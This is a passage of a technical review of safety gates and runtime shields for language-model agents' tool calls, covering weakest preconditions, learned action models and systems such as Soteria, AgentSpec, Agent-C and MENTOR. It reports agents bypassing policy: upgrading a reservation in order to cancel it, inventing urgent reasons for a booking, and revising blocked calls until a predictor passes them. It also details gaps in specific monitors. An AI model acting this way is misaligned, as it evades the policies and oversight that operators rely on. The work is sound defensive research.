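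In the domain that Laule and colleagues invented for the test, a robot arm has to move coloured rings between pegs. Models often leave out the precondition that a ring must have no other ring on top of it, because the instructions never mention it. The second model usually caught this omission. Without the second model, success in this domain fell from 93.3% to 40%. Tool documentation has similar gaps because the people who write it leave out whatever seems obvious to them.

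A working plan is weak evidence that a description is safe to use in a gate. Suppose a model's description of `mv` omits that it can replace an existing file. If the goal is to rename a draft to `report.txt`, the plan will work and the description will pass, even though the move destroyed the old report. A planning test checks the effects that a plan relies on, so it can miss the side effects that a gate mostly depends on. Laule and colleagues don't claim that the generated PDDL is equivalent to the original.

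The other benchmarks they review leave much the same gap. Planetarium tests whether generated PDDL is equivalent to a reference, but only for the problem file, with the actions already given. PlanBench gives the model the preconditions and effects and tests how well it plans with them. Text2World comes closest to what a gate needs, because it compares the parts of a generated domain with a reference. But it supplies the predicates, so it doesn't test whether an author would leave out a fact that matters. A better test for a gate would run the real tool in a sandbox from a varied set of starting states and compare all the changes with the prediction for each state.

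### What Soteria's contracts cover

*SOTERIA* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that plans and monitors an agent's tool calls, using specifications that a language model drafts and people check. The researchers applied it to benchmarks covering airline bookings, online retail, and tasks with files, documents and the terminal. For each benchmark, a model turned the tool definitions and the written policy into formal contracts and rules. The researchers then went through the policy clause by clause and added what was missing. This took a few hours per benchmark and produced 98 rules in total. The first check missed some problems, and the researchers corrected some rules and added others while auditing the results.

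A tool contract in Soteria consists of a precondition on a call's inputs and a postcondition on its inputs and outputs. For example, the contract for a payment tool might require a positive amount and a valid payment method, and guarantee that the tool returns a confirmation number. That postcondition describes the tool's output but not the charge itself. The formal definitions include the state of the environment, but only for judging whether the agent completed its task.

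The policy rules concern the trace. One requires that before cancelling a reservation, the agent has checked it and found that none of its flights has flown. Soteria applies these rules first to the agent's plan and then to each call.

The plan is a graph in which every step makes at most one call, and conditions called guards determine which branch to follow. A program verifier, Dafny, works through it from start to finish. If Σ is everything known before a step, *g* the guard, *P* the call's precondition and *Q* its postcondition, then:

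```
Σ ∧ g → P              the verifier must prove this for the call
Σ′ = Σ ∧ g ∧ Q         this is known after the call
```

In one example, a plan looks up a reservation, calculates how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if that was within 24 hours. The verifier uses the lookup's postcondition to determine what kind of record the next step will receive. It also logs the calls on each path. When it reaches the end of the plan, it finds no check for flown flights before the cancellation, so it rejects the plan before the agent has called any tool. The model gets the error and can try again, up to eight times in the main experiments.

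Soteria's calculation runs forwards and depends on requirements that somebody has already written. It can therefore detect that a plan skips a required check, but not that the rules should have required another one. Regression produces such requirements by working backwards from a harm.

The rules for moving files show the difference. Before moving a file, the agent must get information about it and list a directory, which can be any directory. Neither rule concerns the destination. An agent could look up `draft.txt`, list an unrelated folder and move the draft onto `report.txt` without breaking either rule. The condition derived earlier would block this move if `report.txt` is protected, and it would allow a move to an unused name without any preparation.

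Another rule forbids any terminal command that contains `rm` together with an extension such as `.csv` or `.docx`. It blocks `python transform.py sales.csv`, because "transform" contains "rm", but allows `mv draft.docx report.docx`, which can destroy a document.

Even rules that people have checked can be looser than the policy behind them. The airline's policy is to pay $100 per passenger for a cancelled flight and $50 for a delayed one. One formal rule accepts either amount, and another requires only that the flight's status be cancelled or delayed. Under the rules as listed, an agent could pay $100 per passenger for a delay.

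In one of the unguarded runs, a customer wanted to cancel a reservation. Business-class reservations are eligible for cancellation, so the agent upgraded the reservation to business class and then cancelled it. He and colleagues count the upgrade as a workaround that the policy doesn't permit, and found that the agent had also skipped the flown-flight check. Soteria would have required that check. But its listed rules accept any earlier lookup that shows a business-class reservation, so an agent that upgraded, looked the reservation up again and made the flown-flight check could still cancel. To prevent this, the state would have to include the original cabin class and the constraint would have to refer to it.

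### What Soteria's results measure

While the agent works, a monitor compares each proposed call with the trace and blocks any that would break a rule. The agent can then consult the plan for an alternative. A result that violates the tool's postcondition stops the run, because the contract must be wrong.

He et al. tested Soteria on 207 tasks with four models. They compared it with the same models working unguarded, with a second model that judged each call, and with two monitors that enforce hand-written rules. No run with Soteria broke a rule. The best alternative avoided violations on 93% of tasks.

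The design largely guaranteed full conformance, since the monitor enforces the same rules that the researchers used for scoring. An exception is a rule that requires a later step, such as reading a file back after writing it. Blocking a call can't make an agent take that step, so the plan has to include it. With the monitor switched off, agents with verified plans still committed 12 violations on the airline tasks using one model and 22 using another.

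The table shows the share of tasks the agent completed without breaking any rule. Each cell gives the figure for the best alternative first, then the figure for Soteria.

| Model | Airline | Retail | Files, documents and terminal |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 50.0% → 60.0% | 20.2% → 35.1% | 2.3% → 11.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 36.0% → 62.0% | 38.6% → 45.6% | 2.3% → 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 30.0% → 70.0% | 31.6% → 56.1% | 4.7% → 9.3% |
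| Claude Opus 4.6 | 56.0% → 88.0% | 46.5% → 90.4% | 11.6% → 18.6% |

On average, Soteria's success rate was 1.7 times that of the best alternative. Part of the gain came from getting more work done. Without a plan, Opus often collected everything it needed for a retail task and then passed the customer to a human. It made the expected change in only 57% of the tasks that called for one, compared with all of them when it had Soteria's plans.

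Soteria's gains on files and documents, by contrast, came from fewer rule violations. If tasks completed in violation of the rules also count, Soteria did no better than the best alternative with any of the four models. Opus completed 30.2% of these tasks unguarded and 18.6% with Soteria. The alternatives lost their lead mostly because they wrote files without first looking at the folder or without reading the file back afterwards. These checks are sensible, but skipping them usually does no damage, so the violation counts are weak evidence of how much harm Soteria prevented.

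The main results also come from one attempt per task. He and colleagues repeated the airline tests five times with GPT-5.4-mini, but with three planning attempts instead of eight to save money. Soteria averaged 50.8% and AgentSpec, one of the rule-based monitors, averaged 48.0%, with overlapping confidence intervals, but AgentSpec allowed an average of 4.4 violations per run and Soteria allowed none. Planning raised the cost of an airline task with Opus from about 32 cents unguarded to about 80 cents with Soteria, although the file tasks, which need only one plan, became cheaper.

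### ToolGate's weakest precondition

*ToolGate* uses terms from regression, including "weakest precondition", for a different purpose. It keeps a record of trusted facts and gives each tool a contract. The contract's precondition checks whether the record contains what the tool needs, and its postcondition determines whether ToolGate accepts the result and adds it to the record.

The examples mostly involve looking things up. A weather tool requires a location in the record, and its result must include the temperature, conditions and humidity. In one example, the first weather service returns no humidity, so ToolGate discards the result, leaves the record unchanged and tries a second service, which supplies all three.

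That procedure suits tools that only read data. With a payment service, the money may already be gone by the time ToolGate rejects an incomplete receipt. The record would show no payment, and the next tool on the list could pay again. A postcondition on the output can keep bad data out of the record, but it can't prevent or undo the call's effects.

*ToolGate* defines the weakest precondition of tool *t* for a condition Φ as follows, where *S* is the record, *r* the result, and *P* and *Q* the tool's precondition and postcondition:

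```
wp(t, Φ)(S)  =  ∃r [ P(S) ∧ r = Exec(t, S) ∧ Q(S, r) ∧ Φ(Update(S, r)) ]
```

In words, the tool can run, it returns an acceptable result, and Φ holds in the updated record. ToolGate sets Φ to "true" when deciding whether a tool is admissible, so it checks only whether the tool can run and return an acceptable result. This is close to an executability precondition, and a tool that deletes the wrong file can still pass.

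The ToolGate experiments measure how many tasks an agent completes. On three groups of tasks from MCP-Universe, a benchmark that uses real MCP servers, GPT-5.2 averaged 57.0% with ToolGate and 51.5% with the best alternative. Without any contract checks, ToolGate's average fell to 37.6%. Removing only the postconditions lowered it to 46.2%, and removing only the preconditions lowered it to 52.5%. The contracts rejected 29.4% of tool calls, most often because the model had made up a value, such as a file identifier that didn't exist, or because the tool had reported an empty result as a success. Catching these errors makes an agent more reliable, and some of them would have caused damage, but none of these figures measure how many calls were harmful.

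The formula can include a safety constraint. For file moves, a developer could add the names and contents of files to the record, write an update that marks a replaced file as lost, and set Φ to "every protected file is intact". ToolGate would then block a move onto a protected file before it ran. The hard part is writing the update, which would have to describe the move's effects in full. In ToolGate's own file example, the update for listing a directory only stores the listing in the record. For calls with uncertain outcomes, the formula would also have to cover every possible result.

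## Learned models of the environment

An agent's software usually records every call and its result, so a program might learn what each tool does from these traces without a person having to describe it. Regression works better on some learned models than on others. A symbolic action model lists preconditions and effects, like a PDDL description, and regression works on it directly. A model written as program code computes the next state from the current one, and program verifiers can often work backwards through it. A neural model predicts what will appear next from the current screen or text and a proposed action. Neural models suit websites and desktops, where nobody has a list of facts, but they contain no written conditions that regression could substitute into.

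### Inferring preconditions and effects

To learn a symbolic model, a program needs the state before and after each call. The table below lists four facts for each of three successful file moves. Each cell gives the value before and after the move.

| Move | File at the old name | File at the new name | Backup running | A file has been lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | yes → no | no → yes | yes → yes | no → no |
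| 2 | yes → no | no → yes | no → no | no → no |
| 3 | yes → no | yes → yes | no → no | no → yes |

Stern and Juba (2017), in *Efficient, Safe, and Probably Approximately Complete Learning of Action Models*, derive limits on the preconditions and effects from such observations. If *s* is the state before a call and *s′* the state after it, then:

```
pre(a)  ⊆  facts true in every s

facts that became true in some call  ⊆  eff(a)  ⊆  facts true in every s′
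```

"Facts" here include negative ones, such as "no file at the new name". Successful calls can't show whether a fact that always held was necessary or a coincidence. Stern and Juba's algorithm treats such a fact as necessary, so it keeps the longest possible list of preconditions and the shortest possible list of effects.

After move 1, the learned preconditions are a file at the old name, no file at the new name, a running backup and no lost files. Move 2 succeeded without a backup, so the algorithm drops that condition. The learned effects are that the old name becomes free and the new name becomes taken. The real command needs only a file at the old name, but the learned model also excludes moves onto existing files because the examples include no such move.

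### The safety guarantee

Stern and Juba call a learned model safe if, in every state where its precondition for an action holds, the real action can run and leads to exactly the state the model predicts. They prove that their algorithm always produces a safe model when its assumptions hold.

The proof is easier for preconditions than for effects. The algorithm removes a condition only after a call has succeeded without it, so it never removes a real precondition. It can, however, miss an effect. Suppose a tool makes folders public, but every recorded call was on a folder that was already public. Nothing changed in those calls, so the algorithm does not learn the effect. But "the folder is public" was true before every call, so it remains a learned precondition, and the model never permits the call on a private folder, where the missing effect would matter.

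The model's predictions are exact wherever it permits a call, so a safety constraint regressed through the model is also exact there. *Safe Learning of PDDL Domains with Conditional Effects* (Mordoch, Scala and colleagues, 2024) calls such models safe partly because constraints that a planner enforces in the model also hold in the real execution.

A gate must not treat a learned precondition as an ordinary executability precondition, though. When a learned precondition is false, the call may well run, but nobody has recorded what it does. After moves 1 and 2, a gate that took "no file at the new name" to be a requirement of the tool would allow overwriting, the same mistake as trusting the published description of `move_file`. The gate should instead use this rule:

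```
allow(s)  ≡  learned precondition holds in s
             ∧  regressed constraint holds in s
```

The original algorithm learned about each combination of objects separately, so observations of moving one file gave it no information about moving another. Juba, Le and Stern (2021), in *Safe Learning of Lifted Action Models*, extended it to actions with parameters. They also proved that no other safe model consistent with the same observations permits more than theirs, so a learner that permitted more would have to guess beyond what those observations show.

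Stern and Juba note that no finite number of traces can guarantee the exact model, but more data reduces refusals. In an example with trucks and packages, Juba and colleagues calculate that 324 recorded plans are enough for 95% confidence that the model will fail on at most 5% of similar new tasks, regardless of how many trucks or packages there are. In experiments on 12 standard planning domains, the algorithm recovered the real model from at most two plans. Safety doesn't depend on the amount of data, but with very few traces the agent is refused most of the time.

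The assumptions are that every action has only one possible outcome, the record of the state is complete and correct, and no effect depends on the state. Juba and colleagues consider them reasonable for digital environments such as video games, but many real tools violate at least one. A payment with an unknown fee has several possible outcomes. If the record omits mailbox forwarding rules, the learned model can't include their absence as a precondition. A single wrongly recorded state can remove a real precondition from the list.

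*Learning Safe Numeric Planning Action Models* (2023) proves that no safe learner can learn a precondition of the form *x* ≤ *y* from successful runs. A person would therefore have to write preconditions such as "the payment is no larger than the balance."

*Action Model Learning with Guarantees* (2024) keeps every model that fits the observations. A gate could use these models to refuse fewer calls without guessing, by allowing a call if the constraint holds afterwards under all of them. For example, if the models disagree only about whether moving a file changes its timestamp, the disagreement doesn't affect whether a constraint against losing files holds.

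### Conditional and quantified effects

No fixed list of effects fits all three moves in the table, because move 3 destroyed a file by overwriting it, while moves 1 and 2 destroyed nothing.

Mordoch and colleagues' algorithm, Conditional-SAM, handles this by keeping a list of conditions that could trigger each effect. When a call doesn't produce the effect, it crosses out every condition that held beforehand. When a call does produce the effect, it crosses out every condition that did not hold. If each condition is a single fact, the three moves leave only one possible trigger for the lost file, "a file at the new name". Regression then gives the unsafe precondition derived earlier, except for directories, which this table doesn't record.

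Without move 2, "no backup running" would also remain on the list. Conditional-SAM would then permit a move only when both candidates hold or neither does, because the outcome is certain only in those cases. A gate that forbids losing files would also block the move when both hold.

The same caution applies to effects that nobody has observed. Mordoch and colleagues give the example of a flu medicine that causes an allergic reaction in patients with a rare blood type. If no patient in the traces had that blood type, the traces don't contain the reaction. The learned model still doesn't permit the treatment for such patients, because the traces can't rule out that their blood type triggers an unobserved effect.

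This takes a lot of data. With 50 yes-or-no facts, each effect has about 100 possible conditions that use one fact, about 5,000 that use up to two and about 167,000 that use up to three. Mordoch and colleagues prove that the number of examples any safe learner needs grows exponentially with the number of facts in a condition. Someone has to set the maximum number of facts per condition in advance, and the guarantee doesn't cover a harm that depends on more. The algorithm also assumes that each effect has only one triggering condition.

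*Learning Action Models with Conditional and Quantified Effects via Uncertainty-Guided Exploration* (Jewett, Solow and Saisubramanian, 2026) presents OHCAM, a system that learns faster by giving up the guarantee. OHCAM starts with the simplest explanations and adds a condition only if it removes enough prediction errors. It then tries the actions for which the remaining explanations' predictions differ most. It also learns quantified effects, which change objects the call doesn't name. For example, a robot that wipes a plate knocks off a can standing on it, much as deleting an order can delete its items.

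The table shows the percentage of test tasks completed in six simulated planning domains after learning from 100 actions. OHCAM chose its own actions, while Conditional-SAM learned from expert demonstrations.

| Domain | OHCAM | Conditional-SAM |
|---|---|---|
| Satellite | 96% | 100% |
| Maintenance | 100% | 98% |
| Briefcase | 100% | 60% |
| Miconic | 100% | 82% |
| CityCar | 70% | 10% |
| Nurikabe | 96% | 0% |

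Jewett and colleagues explain that Conditional-SAM learned overly restrictive conditions in the larger domains, so its low scores there result from refusals rather than harm. On a real robot arm, OHCAM completed all 15 test tasks after 250 actions. A model without conditional effects completed 20% of the tasks in one setting and 40% in the other.

OHCAM would be a better planner than Conditional-SAM, but this evidence doesn't show that it would be a better gate. A gate has to prevent rare harms, such as a file lost once in a hundred moves, and OHCAM may treat these as noise because it favors simple explanations.

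### Learning from images

All these methods start from recorded facts. Other researchers have tried to learn action models from images, where a program first has to work out which facts hold.

In *Neurosymbolic Action Model Learning under Partial Observability*, Kikaj, De Smet and colleagues (2026) tested NeSyAM, their system for learning the preconditions and effects of actions from images. The six visual planning domains they used, including stacked blocks and a sliding puzzle, contain 90 action-fact pairs in which the fact is a real precondition or effect of the action. NeSyAM identified all 90 from complete images and an average of 88 or 89 when parts of the images were hidden. An earlier system, ROSAME-I, identified 87 from complete images and 61 or 68 when parts were hidden.

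NeSyAM did much worse on the other 101 pairs, in which the fact is unrelated to the action. Even with complete images, it wrongly found a connection in about 73 of them. Kikaj and colleagues attribute such errors mainly to learning only from successful actions, which can't show whether a fact was required or just happened to be true. A false precondition causes needless refusals, and a false effect makes the model predict the wrong state.

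*PSALM-V* (Zhu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to propose preconditions and effects, try out plans and revise its proposals after failures. In ALFRED, a simulated household, the system completed 74% of tasks, compared with 37% for Claude 3.7 planning without a symbolic model. Its descriptions scored 91 out of 100 there on F1, a measure that penalises both missing and invented conditions, and 100 in two simpler games, RTFM and Overcooked-AI. With a real robot arm stacking blocks, the system recovered every precondition and effect after an average of 9.3 actions, though the arm met only 66.7% of the goal conditions.

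In these two projects, people still supplied some of the vocabulary or the action names. *From Pixels to Predicates* (Athalye, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) uses a vision-language model to generate most of the predicates. The model often generates more than 100, and an optimiser keeps the few that make planning efficient, such as whether a table has anything on it. The system learned from 6 demonstrations of clearing a table and 10 of making juice. With a real robot, it found a correct plan in 15 of 15 table trials and 10 of 15 juice trials, compared with 11 and 5 for a vision-language model that planned directly. All the learned system's failures in these trials came from misreading a predicate in a new scene.

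A gate would need a different test for which predicates to keep. The predicate "this is the only copy" doesn't help an agent finish an ordinary filing task, so an optimiser that rewards efficient planning would probably discard it.

### Models written as program code

A program can describe a file move very compactly. In this Python example, `files` maps each name to the contents stored under it:

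```
def move(files, a, d):
    after = dict(files)
    after[d] = after.pop(a)
    return after
```

The assignment replaces whatever was stored under `d`, so the program models overwriting without an explicit rule for it. Working backwards, a verifier can derive that contents are lost exactly when `d` is already in `files` and differs from `a`. This version doesn't handle directories, which would need their own branch.

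Learned code models don't necessarily represent all the state that a safety constraint depends on. *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a survey, describes Code2World, which generates programs that display the predicted next screen, for example as a web page. After a deletion, the page might show a shorter list of volumes without representing the backups stored on the deleted one. Tool calls also change hidden state that the agent can't observe directly, according to the survey. To regress a constraint on backups, a verifier needs a program that updates the backups.

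A learned program that updates the right facts may still be wrong in states outside its training examples, because many programs can fit the same observations. The safety guarantee for symbolic models doesn't cover learned programs. Comparing the program with the real tool in a sandbox can reveal mistakes, but this testing has the same limits as fuzzing.

### Neural predictors as safety checks

Researchers have trained neural models of the environment mostly to help agents complete tasks. *SeerGuard* (2026) distinguishes models that predict the next screen as text from those that predict its pixels. One text model, WebWorld, learned from more than a million interactions with websites. SeerGuard uses prediction for safety on mobile phones. It screens the user's instruction, then assesses the predicted result of each action before the agent carries it out.

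*SafePred* (2026) describes a similar check for agents that operate a desktop computer. The check improved the agent's safety on OS-Harm, a set of risky computer tasks, with several different language models as predictors. The remaining failures depended on how well the predictor reasoned and how well people had written the safety policy.

*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such gains come from the predictions. In one arrangement, the agent could choose to consult a predictor. In another, a gate blocked any action with a bad predicted outcome and prompted the agent to revise it. The table compares agents using the gate with agents that had no predictor, on a set of digital workflows. Both scores run from 0 to 100, and the safety score measures how well the agent kept to its permitted tools, resources and information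 flows.

| Agent's model | Safety, no predictor → gate | Task completion, no predictor → gate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 → 85.1 | 83.6 → 82.4 |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 → 72.2 | 88.1 → 88.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 → 74.5 | 85.7 → 77.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 → 78.3 | 89.8 → 85.2 |

The gate improved safety with all four models but used about 6.3 times as many tokens per task. Optional advice was less reliable and lowered the safety score for Qwen and GLM. On simulated household tasks, the gate raised the share of tasks confirmed as both completed and safe from 20.4% to 33.0% for Gemini, but lowered it for the other three models.

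Overall accuracy is a poor guide to a predictor's value. If 5 calls in 100 are risky, a predictor that labels every call safe is 95% accurate but catches none of the risky ones. Zhao and colleagues tested seven predictors and found that some had fairly high accuracy but missed many risky steps. Several missed considerably more when they had to predict beyond the next action.

They also altered the predictions for Qwen. Replacing the explanations with irrelevant text raised the safety score by another 3.5 points but lowered task completion by 10.5. Reversing the predictions gave a safety score of 90.1 and task completion of only 13.7. An agent that gets little done has few opportunities to break a rule, so a higher safety score doesn't show that the predictor detected the danger.

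In another test, the gate ran each proposed action in a sandbox instead of predicting its result. The safety score was 84.7, about the same as with the learned predictor, and violations still occurred later in the tasks, so predicting single actions more accurately would probably not have helped much here.

Agents can also exploit a predictor's mistakes unintentionally. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes a model predicts too optimistically. A simple form of this can occur when an agent keeps revising a blocked call until a version passes, because the predictor may have wrongly classed that version as safe.

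### From one prediction to a set of unsafe states

A system can test a proposed tool call by using a neural predictor to predict the next state, then checking whether that state violates the safety constraint. *R-WoM* (2025) describes computer-use agents that extend this to several steps by simulating a short sequence of actions for each option. But each test covers only one starting state, so unlike regression, which works backward from the constraint, it doesn't yield the set of unsafe states. Three additions could partly fill this gap.

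**Sampling** means running the predictor on many starting states. If it predicts no harm for any of 3,000 randomly chosen states, we can be 95% confident that it would predict harm for fewer than one in a thousand states drawn the same way. This does not protect against an incorrect predictor or an attacker who can choose the state.

Searching for a state where the learned model predicts harm can give the reviewer a concrete case to try in a sandbox. Finding none proves little unless the search covered every state in some limited range.

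**Extraction** replaces the predictor with a simpler model for which weakest preconditions can be computed. Anderson, Chaudhuri and Dillig (2022) do this for control problems in *Guiding Safe Exploration with Weakest Preconditions*. They describe computing a weakest precondition through a complex model, such as a deep network, as intractable. Their system, SPICE, approximates the learned model near the current state with linear equations and an error bound, then uses this approximation to compute the weakest precondition of the safety constraint.

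In their example, a car must keep its speed *v* at or below 1. Each step changes the speed by 0.1 times the acceleration *a*, plus an unknown error of at most 0.01 either way. The current speed is 0.9. Taking the worst error at each step, regression through two steps gives:

```
0.9 + 0.1·a₀ + 0.01 ≤ 1             so  a₀ ≤ 0.9
0.9 + 0.1·a₀ + 0.1·a₁ + 0.02 ≤ 1    so  a₀ + a₁ ≤ 0.8
```

This is the same reasoning as for a payment with an uncertain fee, except that the equations come from a learned model. The guarantee is probabilistic. If the model's error has a 99.9% chance of staying within its bound at each step, the car has at least a 99.5% chance of still being safe after five steps.

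On ten control benchmarks, SPICE had on average 89% fewer safety violations during training than one established method and 73% fewer than another. In one benchmark, SPICE had 6 violations while the other two methods had more than 2,300 each, but in three it had more violations than the stronger alternative. Anderson and colleagues suggest that the linear approximation and the short time horizon may explain the worse results.

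The approximation suits speeds and positions, which change gradually. It doesn't work for files, because a file either exists at the destination or doesn't, with no intermediate state. For software tools, it would be better to extract a model by running the predictor on many states and giving the results to a symbolic learner such as Conditional-SAM. Regression would work on the learned symbolic model, but the guarantee would cover only the predictor's behaviour, not the tool's. Running the real tool in a sandbox instead of the predictor would remove that weakness.

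No published work appears to have derived a precondition by regressing a safety constraint through a learned model of real software tools. SPICE combines a learned model with weakest preconditions, but only for control problems. ProbGuard, which the next section covers, learns from agents' traces but estimates the probability of reaching an unsafe state instead of deriving a precondition.

### Rare harms and irreversible tools

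Traces contain little information about the states where a gate matters most, because competent people avoid them. Few recorded sessions include someone deleting a production database, for example. Rare failures may also be missing by chance. If a tool does damage once in 10,000 calls, a record of 1,000 calls has about a 90% probability of containing no example.

If the damage depends on a recorded fact, a safe learner refuses the call in states unlike those in its data, as with the rare blood type. OHCAM would leave the effect out of its model, and a neural predictor would give an answer without any sign that it was unreliable. If the damage depends on a fact that nobody recorded, or occurs at random, even the safe learner's guarantee fails.

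Experiments could fill the gaps, but the most informative experiment may also be the most harmful. When OHCAM's explanations differ on what a deletion removes, it favours trying the deletion. PSALM-V learns from failed plans and resets the environment to its starting state after each one, but a sent email can't be undone. Stern and Juba rule out experiments and learn only from plans that have already succeeded.

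A disposable copy avoids this conflict for some tools. Files are the most promising case because a program can restore a test folder in seconds. If the starting states are varied enough, Conditional-SAM could learn the conditions from the recorded changes. A similar approach works for databases if the copy keeps the real foreign-key settings. If the copy lacked CASCADE, the learned description would wrongly show that deleting an order removes only one row. For payments and email, a provider's test mode may leave out fees, delays or forwarding, so a person would still have to add those effects to the learned description.

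## Runtime shields for language-model agents

A runtime shield compares each call an agent proposes with rules prepared in advance. Most checks built for language-model agents don't predict what a call will do. Classical shields compute their rules from a model of the environment. Most of the shields described here don't use such a model, so developers can apply them to tools whose effects nobody has described. The rules contain whatever their author knows about those effects.

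### Triggers and predicates

AgentSpec, one of the systems that Soteria's developers used for comparison, is a small language for writing such rules. Wang, Poskitt and Sun (2025), in *AGENTSPEC*, give this example:

```
rule @inspect_transfer
trigger
    Transfer
check
    !is_to_family_member
enforce
    user_inspection
end
```

Before any call to `Transfer`, the shield runs the predicate `is_to_family_member`, an ordinary Python function. If the recipient isn't a family member, the shield prompts the user. A rule can instead stop the agent, run a fixed action or have the model reconsider. A rule with several predicates fires only when all of them hold.

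A rule's author encodes knowledge of an action's effects in the rule's predicates. In tests with a simulated household robot, one rule stops the robot from pouring a liquid unless the target is on a list of things that may get wet, such as houseplants. The rule's author knew that water can damage a laptop, but the rule doesn't describe what pouring does. This rule alone covered 96 of the 250 dangerous scenarios.

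Wang and colleagues also tested AgentSpec on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 risky instructions for coding agents in 25 categories. The agent tried to run code for 422 of them. In two categories, the code turned out not to contain the intended flaw. The rules flagged 333 of the 364 attempts in the other categories, or 91%. Most of the unflagged attempts were in one category, side-channel vulnerabilities. The researchers then reviewed the flagged programs as a user would and let 58 harmless ones run, so about one interruption in six was unnecessary.

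In the household tests, the unguarded agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous tasks, depending on the hazard. With the rules, it carried out none, but its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the predicates took less than 3 milliseconds, while a coding run took about 25 seconds and a household run about 10.

People wrote these rules from the benchmarks' descriptions of each risk, so the results show that the language can express the rules, but not that an author would have thought of them without those descriptions. OpenAI's o1 model wrote rules for the coding agent after seeing a tenth of the cases, and those rules caught 87% of the risky code in the rest. Some of them protected only the files named in the examples. For the household robot, o1 turned a vague guideline about pouring into a ban on all pouring, which would stop the robot from watering a plant.

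### Limits on arguments

Progent (Tianneng Shi and colleagues, 2025) restricts the arguments that a tool may receive. *MENTOR* (Anand, Chatzi and colleagues, 2026) tested Progent on agents that had to follow company manuals. One rule required the `travel_class` of a flight booking to be economy, business or first.

In one task, the user asks for a business-class seat on a 90-minute flight. The manual forbids this unless there is an urgent business need, and the user hasn't mentioned one. Progent's rule allows the request because "business" is a permitted value. The booking tool rejects it with a message that an urgent need is required, and unguarded agents often respond by inventing one. Progent's rules didn't catch the invented reasons either. A rule that caps each transfer at 500 without counting earlier transfers has the same flaw, because whether the argument is acceptable depends on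 facts outside the call.

A language model can rewrite Progent's rules after each call that Progent allows, but this rarely helped. In tasks about installing software, the agent must check the software and scan it for vulnerabilities before installing anything, so installation should be blocked at first and allowed later. Across all runs of these tasks, Anand and colleagues saw a call change from blocked to allowed only once.

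### Order over the trace

A customer-service agent should identify a customer before it opens an order. Agent-C, which Kamath, Zhang and colleagues (2025) present in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents*, can express this kind of rule. In simplified notation, their example is:

```
before get_order_details(o):
    u = result of an earlier find_user_id_by_email
    u is a user, not an error message
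    state(order_belongs_to(o)) == u
```

Before the agent opens order *o*, it must have successfully looked up a user by email, and that user must own the order. The trace is enough to check the lookup. To check ownership, `state(...)` calls a read-only function supplied by the tool's developer, so a rule can use facts that no earlier call returned. Agent-C assumes that no other process changes those facts in the meantime.

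For each proposed call, a solver checks whether adding it to the trace would still leave a way to satisfy every rule. If not, Agent-C discards the call. With an open-weight model, Agent-C can then go back to the start of the call and have the model generate a different one, but with a closed model it has to resend the whole prompt.

Reading the state still leaves the author to work out which facts matter. The store's policy is that a refund must go to the original payment method or to an existing gift card in the customer's account. The corresponding rule is:

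```
state(payment_method_same(order_id, payment)) == true
    || contains(payment, "gift_card")
```

The second line accepts any payment identifier that contains the text "gift_card". It doesn't check who owns the card, so it relies on the refund tool to reject one that belongs to someone else. Regression would have produced the ownership check if it had been given a constraint that refunds must go to the customer and a description of where the tool sends the money.

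Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on 115 retail and 50 airline tasks from τ-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. The table compares unguarded agents with agents using Agent-C. A task counts as completed only if the agent also followed the policy.

| Model | Runs that followed the policy, unguarded | Retail tasks completed | Airline tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|
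| Qwen3-32B | retail 37.7%, airline 35.3% | 25.5% → 53.3% | 17.3% → 35.8% |
| GPT-5 | retail 91.9%, airline 71.3% | 71.0% → 73.6% | 38.0% → 42.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | retail 93.0%, airline 70.0% | 76.5% → 80.5% | 42.0% → 43.5% |

Every run with Agent-C followed the policy. As with Soteria, this is largely a result of the design, because the solver rejects any call that breaks a rule. The tests with malicious customers are more informative because the researchers defined the harmful outcome of each one separately. In the retail version, Sonnet carried out the harmful request in 29% of cases when unguarded and never did with Agent-C. Agent-C increased the average time for an ordinary task with Qwen3-32B from 333 to 480 seconds.

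### Rules taken from policy documents

Organisations usually already have policies in ordinary language, so several projects use a language model to translate them. *SHIELDAGENT* (Chen, Kang and Li, 2025) extracts rules for web agents from documents such as the EU's AI Act and company handbooks. GPT-4o rewrites vague rules as conditions that a program can observe, merges duplicates and groups the rules by the action they concern.

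Because some extracted rules will be wrong or unimportant, ShieldAgent gives each one a weight, which it learns from real or simulated data. When an agent proposes an action, the shield uses models and other tools to determine which conditions hold. It then compares acting with not acting:

```
P(option)  is proportional to  exp( total weight of the rules it satisfies )

allow  if  P(act) − P(don't act)  ≥  ε
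```

Suppose one rule, with weight 2, forbids deleting records without confirmation, and another, with weight 1, requires deleting records that a customer wants removed. A customer has asked for a deletion that nobody has confirmed. Deleting satisfies only the second rule and not deleting satisfies only the first, so deleting has a probability of 0.27 and not deleting has a probability of 0.73. With ε set to 0, the shield blocks the deletion. If training had reversed the weights, the shield would have allowed the deletion. Weights are a sensible way to handle unreliable rules, but they don't suit a constraint that must never be broken.

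ShieldAgent identified 90.1% of the violated rules, with a false-positive rate of 4.8%, on a benchmark that Chen and colleagues built from attacks on web agents in six environments. It outperformed the best earlier method by 11.3% and reduced inference time by 58.2%. These figures don't measure how many tasks the protected agents completed.

MENTOR, the system that Anand and colleagues built, starts from a manual for a particular job. In their main example, an agent booking business trips must check the distance before it books anything, may not book flights under 500 km, and may book business class only if there is an urgent reason and no economy seat. A language model translates each requirement into logic. For a trip from *x* to *y*, the first becomes:

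```
¬( booked_train(x, y) ∨ booked_flight(x, y) )  W  checked_distance(x, y)
```

`W` stands for "weak until". The rule forbids booking until the distance check happens, or throughout the task if the check never happens. The shield tracks each route separately, so checking the distance from Toronto to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

MENTOR then turns the requirements into a game between the agent and its environment, as in classical shield synthesis. A position in this game records which requirements are still open, such as a booking that the agent has yet to make, but not what has happened to seats or money. MENTOR uses the game to compute which calls would break a requirement now or make a later breach unavoidable, and which would bring the task closer to completion. It can therefore suggest another call when it blocks one.

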